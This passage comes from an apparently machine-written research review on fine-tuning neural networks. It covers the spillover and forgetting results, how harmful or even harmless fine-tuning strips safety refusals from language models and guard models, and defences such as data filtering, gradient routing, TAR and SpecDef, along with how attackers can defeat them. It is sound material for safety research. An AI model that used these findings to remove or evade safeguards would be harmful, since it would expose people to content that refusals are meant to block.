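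Fine-tuning also affects some layers more than others. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) fine-tuned 15 language models and measured how much their activations changed at seven depths on a fixed set of 290 texts. In 189 of 190 ordinary runs, the change grew towards the output. The final layer accounted for 42% of the total in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2.

Later layers might change more only because they receive larger updates. To test this, Billa rescaled every layer's update at each step to 0.1% of the size of that layer's weights. In models whose attention layers feed into the feed-forward layers, later layers still changed more in 10 of 12 combinations of model and training objective. In models where the attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel, the pattern clearly persisted in only 2 of 8. This difference narrowed in models with more than a billion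 parameters.

A structure in the early layers should therefore be more likely to keep working as before. However, Billa measured activations rather than distances from a constraint set, and activations in later layers also reflect changes in earlier ones. By contrast, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the share of changed weights was similar in nearly every layer.

### Does a shorter move mean less forgetting?

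In the experiments of Piskorz and colleagues, a short move preserved the network's properties. Fine-tuning at the lower learning rate changed the average score on seven unrelated tests by at most 1.3 percentage points. At the higher rate, the score fell by 11 to 14 points.

When Shenfeld and colleagues compared different training methods, the distance a network's weights moved was a poor predictor of how much it forgot. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it on the digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the change in the network's output probabilities on the new task explained 96%. Some networks forgot after their weights moved only a little, and others moved far without forgetting. Lowering the learning rate can therefore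 reduce forgetting on average, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular behaviour survives.

### A small change that flips another answer

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it classifies an input as "yes" if the output is positive. Both weights start at 1, so the output for the input (1, 0) is 1. The model is then fine-tuned on that input alone, with a target output of 0.98. The gradient for w₂ is zero, so training changes only w₁, which falls to 0.98. The weights have moved by 0.02, or 1.4% of their overall size.

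Before fine-tuning, the output for the input (10, −9.9) was 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, so the model answered yes. After fine-tuning, the output is 9.8 − 9.9 = −0.1, so it answers no. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about this input, and the model's answer on the training example did not change.

Suppose the owner starts with a loss of half the squared error and adds a penalty of ½λ times the squared distance from the old weights. The first weight then falls by 0.02/(1 + λ). The penalty shrinks the wanted and unwanted changes by the same factor. With λ = 0.25, the answer to the second input still changes from yes to no. Keeping it at yes requires λ to be above 1, which blocks more than half of the intended edit.

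A move about 1.4 times as long would have worked better. Lowering w₁ to 0.98 and w₂ to about 0.9798 makes the full edit and keeps the second output at 0.1. Gradient descent on the first example alone can't reach this solution because it can't change w₂. It would reach it if the training data also included the second input, with its old output as the target.

### The spillover theorem

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that changes on other inputs are sometimes unavoidable for models fine-tuned with gradient descent. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on a chosen set of other inputs. In simplified notation, their result is

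spillover ≥ c × (γ‖r‖/σ)²,

where r lists the model's errors on the fine-tuning examples before training, and c is a constant. The number σ is the largest change in the fine-tuning outputs that a weight change of size 1 can cause. The overlap γ measures how strongly the same kind of weight change affects the other inputs. To find it, consider every direction that can be built from the gradients of the fine-tuning outputs, and take the one that affects the other inputs least. The overlap is the typical change in their outputs (the root of the mean square) per unit of movement in that direction.

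For a linear model, every gradient step is a combination of the fine-tuning gradients, so the total move is too. Removing errors of total size ‖r‖ requires a move of at least ‖r‖/σ. Each unit of that move changes the other outputs by at least γ on average, which proves the bound with c = ½. In the two-weight model, γ = 10, σ = 1 and ‖r‖ = 0.02, so the spillover must be at least 0.02. The output actually changed by 0.2, so the spillover, which is half the square of that change, was exactly 0.02.

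The theorem requires the lazy regime because, for nonlinear models, the proof has to show that the gradients change too little during training to matter. Here a small move confines the update to a few directions, so it cannot avoid changing the outputs on other inputs, although engineers usually find a small move reassuring.

The theorem assumes squared error and gradient descent with steps small enough to fit all the fine-tuning examples. The gradients of the fine-tuning outputs must be linearly independent, and all gradients must vary smoothly near the starting weights. The initial errors must be small compared with a combination of these quantities and γ. The theorem does not require infinite width or a particular architecture.

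### Larger fine-tuning sets and movement penalties

The guarantee weakens as the fine-tuning set grows, because γ is the smallest effect over a set of directions and each new example adds a direction to that set. Suppose the owner of the two-weight model adds the example (0, 1) and keeps its output at 1. The gradients now span the whole plane, including a direction that leaves the output for (10, −9.9) unchanged, so γ and the bound both fall to zero. The theorem no longer rules out a harmless update, but training still changes w₁ to 0.98 and leaves w₂ alone, so the answer flips as before.

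More generally, γ can be positive only if the other inputs supply at least as many independent gradients as the fine-tuning examples. For a single other input with one output, the theorem is useful only if there is one fine-tuning example, also with one output. A broad set of other inputs allows more fine-tuning examples.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear models and on small networks, including one with a single attention layer. They pre-trained each model on two groups of artificial inputs, changed the labels of a few examples from the first group, and measured spillover on the second. Spillover grew with the overlap between the groups. It also rose when they made the second group's inputs larger, even though this moved them further from the first group. In a linear model, this happens because doubling an input doubles the effect of any weight change on its output.

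With 100 fine-tuning examples, a penalty on movement kept the attention model's weights much closer to their starting values, but spillover remained large where the overlap was large. Awasthi and colleagues recommend controlling the direction of an update as well as its size. They also suggest that spillover could explain cases such as a language model that adopted a 19th-century persona after fine-tuning on archaic bird names. They did not test this on large language models, which are usually trained with a different loss and optimiser from those in their experiments.

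### Which properties have room for a small change?

In a linear model, the shortest weight change that can flip an answer is

distance of the output from the threshold / size of the output's gradient.

For the input (10, −9.9), the smallest weight change that can flip the answer is 0.1/14.07, or about 0.007. Fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.02, nearly three times as far. With an output of 5 for an input of the same length, flipping the answer would have taken a move of at least 0.36. The same update can therefore leave most of a model's answers intact and flip those near the threshold, which an average score may not reveal.

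Approximate locality allows small nonzero off-local weights, so it can survive a short move. If all the off-local weights start at zero and the total move is 5% of the final weights' norm, the norm of the off-local weights cannot exceed 5% of that final norm, whatever the data. The pattern of large weights also survives if the gap between the large and small weights is wider than the changes. Neither guarantee extends to the network's outputs.

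Even a small deviation breaks exact zeros or exact equivariance. Lowering the learning rate makes the violations smaller but does not prevent them, so a designer who needs either property to hold exactly has to write it into the code or ensure that every training step preserves it.

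## How do trained-in safeguards fare under fine-tuning?

Refusal is a trained-in property without a constraint set, so nothing in a language model's code or weights guarantees that it will last.

### How training produces refusals

A model's pre-training text includes harmful material, so the model learns much of what it would need to answer harmful requests. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations, including some that pair a harmful request with a refusal, and usually follow this with preference tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcome as routing, in which the model still represents harmful content internally, but training has connected that representation to a refusal instead of an answer.

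A small change can break such a connection. Suppose that, at the first word of its reply to a harmful request, a model gives refusals a score of 12 and compliant openings a score of 9. If these are the only options, the probability of a refusal is 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or 95%. Harmless fine-tuning data consist almost entirely of helpful answers. If training on them raises the score of compliant openings by 4 for every request, the probability of a refusal falls to 27%, although the refusal score is still 12. The new data contain no harmful requests, so this drop does not affect the loss, and no weight-space symmetry prevents it.

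### Harmful and harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provide the standard demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then gave them 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of answers that received a 5, the most harmful rating.

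| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca, general instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly, general instructions | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

None of the test instructions appeared in the harmful training data, so the models generalised from a handful of examples to harmful requests of all kinds. Training on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of ordinary instructions, weakened the safeguards less, but developers who use such data may not notice the damage. Refusals weakened most for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Gentler training settings generally preserved more refusals, which fits the last section's finding that models forget less on average when fine-tuning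 changes them less.

### What the 2026 tests add

In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with publicly downloadable weights and up to 8 billion parameters. They used two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, six kinds of harmful fine-tuning and one attack that alters a model's internal activations instead of its weights. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were.

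Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it, even with the limit on lost ability. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning differed little, averaging between 0.76 and 0.84. In preliminary tests, larger size did not help either, and models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.88 and 0.93. Models with published defences mostly did no better than the rest.

Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before any tampering, so not all of these scores reflect lost safety. The base models are a useful comparison because they had only been pre-trained. In the Llama 3 family, tampered chat models refused about as often as tampered base models, so their refusal training had almost no remaining effect. In the Qwen3 family, some effect remained, with the 4-billion-parameter chat model averaging 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version.

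Harmless fine-tuning raised scores much less than malicious attacks did. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the averages were 0.35 and 0.85, respectively. The 0.35 probably overstates what an ordinary developer would see, because it comes from the most harmful of 40 configurations.

Guo and colleagues found far larger safety losses from harmless data. After extra refusal training on 256 examples, Llama 3.1 gave no unsafe answers to the harmful test requests. Full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples then raised the share of unsafe answers to 85.7%.

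Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, likewise conclude that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. They add that many users lack the skill or motive to remove them, so the concern is with highly motivated people. They also identify a key gap in the evidence about how well protections against such misuse work in practice.

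### Guard models

Some developers put a separate guard model in front of a language model to screen requests. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples, using low-rank updates. Refusals of harmful prompts fell from 85% to zero for IBM's Granite Guardian and from 35% to 5% for WildGuard.

The test had only 20 harmful prompts, so 85% means 17 of them. A keyword search classed all of Granite Guardian's outputs as ambiguous, neither refusing nor complying, so the model had not begun approving harmful requests. A guard that gives no verdict is useless, but training on Alpaca, which consists of general instructions and answers, may only have taught the model to stop giving verdicts.

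Ismail Hossain and colleagues attribute the collapse to specialisation. They argue that guard models hold the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts in a few directions of their activations, which fine-tuning easily overwrites. In Granite Guardian's last layer, the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt fell to zero. The similarity between its activations before and after fine-tuning also fell to zero, as one would expect if the whole model had broken down and not just its ability to separate the two kinds of prompt. In WildGuard, refusals disappeared even though the separation between harmful and harmless prompts rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, so the model apparently still distinguished the prompts but no longer used the distinction when responding.

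The evidence that guard models are unusually fragile is weak. Ismail Hossain and colleagues compare them with general-purpose models, for which they cite a drop of about 55 percentage points. They attribute that figure to Qi and colleagues, whose largest change from harmless data was 26 points. Guo and colleagues measured an 86-point change in Llama 3.1, which is as large as Granite Guardian's, though it followed full fine-tuning.

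### A wrapper over intact abilities

One explanation for such losses is that safety training only adds a thin layer over the ability to answer harmful requests and leaves that ability intact. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls this layer a wrapper and studies it in models small enough for their internal workings to be examined.

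Researchers trained a transformer to count letters in strings, almost always the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could keep counting a and add one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons made the model count a again, and a linear readout could still recover that count from the activations. When retrained on the original task, the model reached perfect accuracy after about 3,000 steps, while a comparison network that had started out counting b took 4,500 steps and needed a higher learning rate.

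Fine-tuning did not always produce a wrapper. In a related experiment, fine-tuning at a higher learning rate on data without the shortcut changed the model's attention pattern itself.

Jain and colleagues also tested language models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table compares one of these models with a control that had not been trained on any twists before the final training.

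| Steps of final training | Twists, after earlier removal | Twists, never seen before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Both models started at 12%, so behaviour alone could not have distinguished them, but one relearned much faster. The percentages are all multiples of one sixteenth, allowing for rounding, so each may be based on as few as 16 stories. Training loss also fell within 30 to 300 steps in the models that had previously learned twists, and it never fell as low in the controls.

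Qi and colleagues brought back harmful answers with a few harmful examples, which is what we would expect if refusal is a wrapper. It is less obvious why harmless examples would remove the wrapper too. Jain and colleagues revived each ability by training on that same ability, so their experiments don't test whether unrelated data can remove a wrapper.

To find the missing step, Guo and colleagues computed refusal and compliance scores from every layer's activations. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher, much as in the calculation with scores of 12 and 9. This supports a version of the wrapper account in which the refusal signal survives but something else outweighs it.

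Their other evidence is less convincing. Copying the last layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one removed 96.9% of the difference between the two models' preferences for refusing. But the model computes its scores directly from those activations, which carry the results of every earlier layer, so almost any cause of the difference would have given a figure near 100%. They also made the fine-tuned models begin each answer with an apology, which cut unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. But a refusal is the natural continuation of an apology in any text, so a model without safety training might respond the same way.

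### Few directions and a curved path

The wrapper account locates safety in a small part of the network's computation. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, locate it in a few directions of weight space. Near the original model, they approximate the loss of safety as

½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where Δ is the change in the weights. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a move in each direction changes the model's answers to safety-related prompts. They assume that a few directions account for nearly all of F.

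Random updates would then be almost harmless. If 100 of 8 billion directions matter, only about one 80-millionth of a random update's squared length lies in them. Springer and colleagues argue that real fine-tuning can start out just as harmless and still cause damage, because its path curves toward the directions that matter.

Fine-tuning can reduce safety even if its first step does not, as a model with two weights shows. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −w₁ − w₁w₂ and the reduction in safety is 50w₂², so only w₂ affects safety. Both weights start at zero, where the gradient of the fine-tuning loss is (−1, 0), so the first training step changes only w₁. Once w₁ is positive, the gradient for w₂ is −w₁, and the second step changes w₂ as well. Under gradient flow, w₁ grows roughly as t and w₂ as t²/2, where t is the training time. The reduction in safety is then about 12.5t⁴, so doubling the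 training time from 0.1 to 0.2 increases it sixteenfold, from 0.00125 to 0.02.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version for gradient flow over a short initial period. Weighted by its effect on safety, the movement into the sensitive directions is at least

γt²/2 − εt,

apart from terms of order t³. Here ε limits the overlap between the first gradient and the sensitive directions, and γ measures how strongly the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them. With ε = 0, the loss of safety grows at least as fast as t⁴. A defence that only checks the first gradient would miss this, although in the two-weight model one that removed the w₂ component at every step would prevent it.

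The theorem shows that curvature can cause a collapse, but not that it causes the collapses seen in practice. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ in a language model because it would take too much compute. Damage from curvature grows as t⁴, which is slow at first. Damage from direct overlap, the kind the spillover theorem covers, grows as t² and would dominate early on. Collapse within a few training steps may therefore owe more to overlap than to curvature.

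They did confirm that F is concentrated in a few directions. To test a related prediction, they fine-tuned two small models on seven data sets and measured how much each finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions. Under full fine-tuning, this overlap separated the data sets that made models harmful from those that did not, with one exception. Under LoRA, the low-rank method, the overlap did not clearly track harm. Since the overlap depends only on the finished update, it can't show whether the weights followed a curved path or a straight one.

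To test whether the initial direction matters, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. The version of Llama 3.1 with 256 refusal examples then gave 54% unsafe answers, compared with 83% after training on random examples. Avoiding initial overlap therefore helped, but it did not come close to preserving the refusals. The remaining damage could come from a curved path or from any process that disturbs refusals regardless of the data.

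The two groups also disagree about how sharp the safety directions are. In Springer and colleagues' theory, an aligned model has high curvature in those directions. Guo and colleagues found that extra refusal training lowered this curvature about a hundredfold in most layers, and that harmless fine-tuning then raised it by a factor of 11 in one part of the last layer. They regard this increase as the mechanism of the collapse.

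Curvature may be only a symptom of how likely the model is to refuse. The measure uses the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which, for a choice between two options, is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusal. The value of (1 − p)² is 0.0001 at p = 0.99 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, so measured curvature would fall as refusals became more likely and rise again as the model lost them, whatever caused the loss.

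### Ordinary forgetting

Qi and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, catastrophic forgetting, which is the tendency of networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. If forgetting were the only cause, other skills should decline along with refusals. The table gives results from Guo and colleagues for standard chat models fine-tuned on Alpaca. The knowledge test, MMLU, has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

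| Model and method | Unsafe answers: before, after 100 examples, after 5,000 | Knowledge: before, after 100, after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, all weights | 6%, 75%, 71% | 69%, 55%, 28% |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 6%, 2%, 45% | 69%, 68%, 65% |
| Qwen 2.5, all weights | 7%, 64%, 58% | 74%, 70%, 51% |
| Qwen 2.5, LoRA | 7%, 5%, 9% | 74%, 74%, 72% |

Forgetting clearly contributes to Llama's loss of safety under full fine-tuning. After 100 examples, the margin by which its knowledge score exceeded chance had shrunk by almost a third, and after 5,000 the score was close to chance. Guo and colleagues call the early decline in ability mild, which seems to understate it. Qwen better supports their view that safety is especially fragile, since its knowledge score fell by 4.6 points while its unsafe answers rose by 56 points. The LoRA version of Llama had also lost many of its refusals but little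 knowledge after 5,000 examples.

General knowledge may not be a fair comparison, because pre-training reinforces it for far longer than safety training reinforces refusals. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained models on science questions or news articles before fine-tuning them on the 100 Alpaca examples. The science questions make a poor control, since Llama already scored 92.6% on them and the extra training did not raise its score. Qwen learned from the news articles, with its score rising from 32.1 to 39.4, and lost only 1.5 points after the Alpaca fine-tuning.

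So forgetting alone does not seem to explain the loss of refusals, since it should affect other learned material equally. But unlike news facts, refusals conflict with Alpaca, a data set in which nearly every request receives an answer. A better control would be an arbitrary habit unrelated to safety, such as answering certain questions only with a fixed phrase, trained on as many examples as the refusals. If harmless data erased that habit as fast as it erases refusals, the loss of refusals would not need an explanation specific to safety.

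### Displaced or erased?

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential regions of weight space without erasing it. They correlated each model's losses on individual harmful examples before fine-tuning with its losses on the same examples afterwards. Across three models, the correlation was 0.99 with LoRA and between 0.85 and 0.99 with full fine-tuning. For other kinds of text, it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. They also varied one model's weights along two directions and compared the shape of the loss surface before and after fine-tuning. The shape differed by 1.5% for harmful content and 20% for general text.

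These measures provide little direct evidence about refusals. The LoRA version of Llama 3.1 had a correlation of 0.995, yet its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.4% to 25.5%. A shift that affects all the examples equally doesn't change the correlation. If losses of 7, 8 and 9 fell to 6, 7 and 8, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though every harmful text had become more likely. In Llama 3.1, the average loss on harmful content did fall, from 8.54 to 8.09. The pattern of which harmful texts were more or less likely persisted, but a model could keep that pattern with or without its refusals.

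The claim that fine-tuning displaces safety rather than erasing it is an inference, though the surviving refusal signal in Llama and the separation inside WildGuard both support it. Granite Guardian is the main case that looks like erasure, but fine-tuning may have broken that model altogether.

### Restoring refusals

Refusals lost in fine-tuning come back quickly when someone trains for them. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought unsafe answers down to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. They take this as evidence that the model had kept its internal ability to recognize harm. But their main experiments lack a control like Jain and colleagues', a model that had never learned to refuse. Ten examples might teach such a model to refuse too. A model that refused every request would also score 0%, and multiple-choice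 tests of ability would not reveal this because they usually compare the probabilities of listed answers.

Bach and colleagues restored safety without training on refusals. Their method raises the loss on harmful content while limiting any rise in the loss on the fine-tuning task. It uses an estimate of the task loss's curvature to favour weight changes that barely affect that loss.

| Model | Harmful responses originally | After LoRA fine-tuning | After restoration |
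|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

The loss on the fine-tuning task rose slightly, by 0.1 to 0.2. Restoration was less complete after full fine-tuning, where it cut harmful responses by 57% to 75%. It was also less effective in a harder test, where each reply already began with words that did not refuse. The original Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 47% of these prompts, the fine-tuned model to 78% and the restored model to 63%, so restoration reversed only about half of the increase.

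Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data seems to work less well than adding them afterwards, though the comparison is across different models and tests. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate was 23% instead of 92%. For Alpaca, 250 safety examples lowered it from 32% to 22%, and 1,000 did no better. Ismail Hossain and colleagues instead penalized changes in the activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts. With this penalty, Granite Guardian still refused 75% of the harmful prompts, but LlamaGuard refused only 25%, up from 15% without it.

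All of these repairs work only if someone wants the refusals back. A company that adapts a model for its customers can test it afterwards and retrain it if needed. Someone who removed the refusals on purpose has no reason to do so. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the weights or make users install a corrected version.

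## Can a network be built so that its safeguards resist fine-tuning?

An open-weight model's safeguards have to be in place before release. A constraint in the code gives little protection, because anyone who downloads the weights can rewrite the code. Researchers therefore try to make harmful fine-tuning slow or expensive, either by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the released weights or by making the weights harder to train.

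### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training hides knowledge that a model has already acquired. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to keep a model from acquiring it. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. In the main phase of pre-training, they removed every document flagged by a list of terms related to biological weapons, about 8% of the total. In the shorter final phase, their strong filter again removed every flagged document, while a weaker one used a small classifier to keep some of them.

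O'Brien and colleagues measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. In one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered topics. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models had improved but still scored well below the unfiltered one. The researchers estimate that filtering gives more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after pre-training.

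One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations when a dangerous topic comes up. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text soon undid it, but the same training did not make the filtered models any more capable on such topics.

A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone puts in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract of a relevant paper with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

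Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Removing toxic text from the training data does not consistently make a model harder to turn harmful by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a willingness to comply with harmful requests needs no particular facts. Even for facts, success may depend on the details. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. It also leaves open whether a model can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless data.

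O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They hope the difficulty of getting good training data will be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP data and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect.

### Confining the knowledge to removable modules

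Filtering the training data withholds knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers, and any document the filter misses still trains the whole network. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses both problems. The developer reserves some weights for a topic and directs the updates from text on that topic to those weights. Deleting them after training should then remove the knowledge. The experiments on modular wiring showed that separate modules alone do not guarantee separate functions, but gradient routing directly controls which weights learn from which data.

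Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a stricter version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). For a passage labelled "biology", their method sets the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero. For a passage clearly about something else, it switches off the reserved weights so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Passages with uncertain labels train the whole network. In a test with two languages, unlabelled text in the unwanted language mainly changed the reserved weights, which makes the method more tolerant of labelling errors than filtering.

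Researchers applied gradient routing to a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text it took to restore its biology knowledge to the level of an ordinary model. This took 92 million tokens, compared with 85 and 92 million for two models trained on filtered data. It took only 13 million for a model whose biology knowledge had been erased with RMU, a method applied after training. Gradient routing therefore resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering, though it made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

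Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive topic its own small module in every layer, next to a large core that is always active. With h for the layer's input, its output is

core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + … + m_kE_k(h),

where E₁ to E_k are the modules and each m is 1 or 0. A company that keeps its weights private can switch on the virology module for approved researchers and leave it off for everyone else. In tests with up to 5 billion parameters, switching modules off gave results close to those of separately filtered models.

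The separation is incomplete. In the main experiment on real data, half of the batches on sensitive topics also updated the core, because strict separation makes the model worse at those topics. In a test on children's stories, removing a module raised the loss on its topic only to the level an ordinary model reaches after 61% of its training. A model trained without stories on that topic did about the same, at 65%, so most of the remaining ability apparently came from stories on other topics.

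Roland and colleagues tested recovery with about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number O'Brien and colleagues used, and expect partial recovery with more tokens. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied the idea to larger models, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. The method directs unwanted behaviour into an adapter, a small set of added weights that the developer later removes.

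Once a developer deletes the modules and releases the rest, the model has the same weaknesses as one trained on filtered data. Users can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt or restore it by fine-tuning.

### Training against simulated tampering

A developer can also train a model against simulated attacks. TAR, a method by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning on a copy of the model and adjusts the original weights so that the simulated fine-tuning achieves less. If this works, harmful training that starts from the released weights makes little progress.

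The simulation can cover only some of the ways to fine-tune a model. *Open Technical Problems* notes that each of these methods trains against a narrow class of attacks. Developers often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best result in outside tests is resistance to only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Xiangyu Qi, who led the 2023 experiments on lost refusals, also led one of these outside evaluations. It found that a defence's apparent resistance depends heavily on the attack's settings, and that methods that withstand longer fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

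Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retested ten earlier defences at several learning rates in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. The table gives the average number of steps until a model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio. The higher learning rate is three times the lower one.

| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Steps at the lower rate | Steps at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
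| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 48% | 20 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with RMU | 26% | 30 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with TAR | 29% | 66 | 66 |
| Strongly filtered 6.9B model | 41% | not reached in 510 | 126 |

TAR slowed the training, but 66 steps take very little time. At the lowest rate tested, which is not in the table, the model with TAR was still at 31% after 510 steps, so a test at that rate alone would have made the defence look strong. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning longest, but the comparison is rough because it is a different and weaker model than Llama.

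### Making the loss too steep to train on

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues propose slowing fine-tuning by changing the curvature of the loss. High curvature in one direction forces gradient descent to take small steps, which slows learning in the other directions. Suppose the loss is ½(Lw₁² + w₂²). A gradient step of size η multiplies w₁ by 1 − ηL, so w₁ grows without bound if η is larger than 2/L. With L = 1, one step of size 1 brings both weights to zero. With L = 10,000, the step size has to stay below 0.0002, and w₂ then takes about 3,500 steps to halve.

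For a convex loss whose curvature is at most L, the best general method that uses only gradients comes within ε of the lowest loss after

√(2L‖w₀ − w*‖²/ε) − 1

steps, where w₀ is the starting point and w* the minimum. Making L 10,000 times larger multiplies this number by about 100. However, the formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, and a particular attack may need far fewer. A large L removes the assurance of fast training without proving that training will be slow.

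The SpecDef method greatly enlarges a few of the strongest directions in some weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the outputs, so scores on general tests change by no more than about one point. On Llama 3.1 8B, a strong enough setting made fine-tuning break down at every learning rate tested. Three optimisers that take curvature into account did not overcome the defence. Weaker settings sometimes sped up the early stages of training.

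SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so it suits only developers who don't want anyone to adapt their model. It also fails against experts. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can reduce the largest stretching factor of the weight matrices from M to its k-th root by making the model about k times as large. A factor of one million falls to 1,000 for k = 2 and to 100 for k = 3. Even if the defender raises M enormously, the attacker therefore has to enlarge the model only moderately more. In a test on a small model, the attacker needed 4 to 10 times as many parameters to restore normal training. The researchers conclude that controlling the speed of convergence can prevent accidents but can't provide security against a capable attacker.

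### Constraints that stay active during fine-tuning

A gentler option for accidental damage still allows fine-tuning. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, restrict each weight update so that it barely changes a layer's response to a stored set of harmful prompts.

For example, suppose a layer computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a harmful prompt produces the input (1, 1). Adding (0.3, 0.1) to the weights would raise the output for that prompt by 0.4. Removing the part of the update that points along (1, 1) leaves (0.1, −0.1), which doesn't change the output for that prompt but can still change it for others.

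This protection assumes that the harmful prompt keeps producing the same input to the layer. If fine-tuning changes earlier layers, the input may shift to (1.5, 1), and the permitted update then changes the output. Peng and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps certain internal features of the model near their original values on harmful prompts. For small changes, they split the drift in a layer's output into a part caused by changes in its weights and a part caused by changes in its input, and argue that a defence has to limit both.

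After standard fine-tuning on three ordinary tasks, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 52% of malicious prompts on average, compared with 11% when both constraints were active. Accuracy on the tasks was 85% either way. When half of the training data was harmful, the shares of harmful answers rose to 82% and 31%, respectively.

These constraints are part of the training program rather than the model, so a person who downloads the weights can train them with an ordinary program that leaves the constraints out. They are more useful to a company that lets customers submit data but runs the fine-tuning itself. Only the company then has to cooperate, so the constraints can be applied even if the customer is hostile, though 31% would still be a poor result.

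### The same function can train at different speeds

Filtering and removable modules keep dangerous knowledge out of the released weights, which seems to make them sturdier safeguards but does not guarantee that fine-tuning will be slow to restore that knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues show this in the work on tamper resistance discussed at the start. This is partly because rescaling the weights can change the speed of training without changing the function the network computes, as in the earlier example with the weights u and v.

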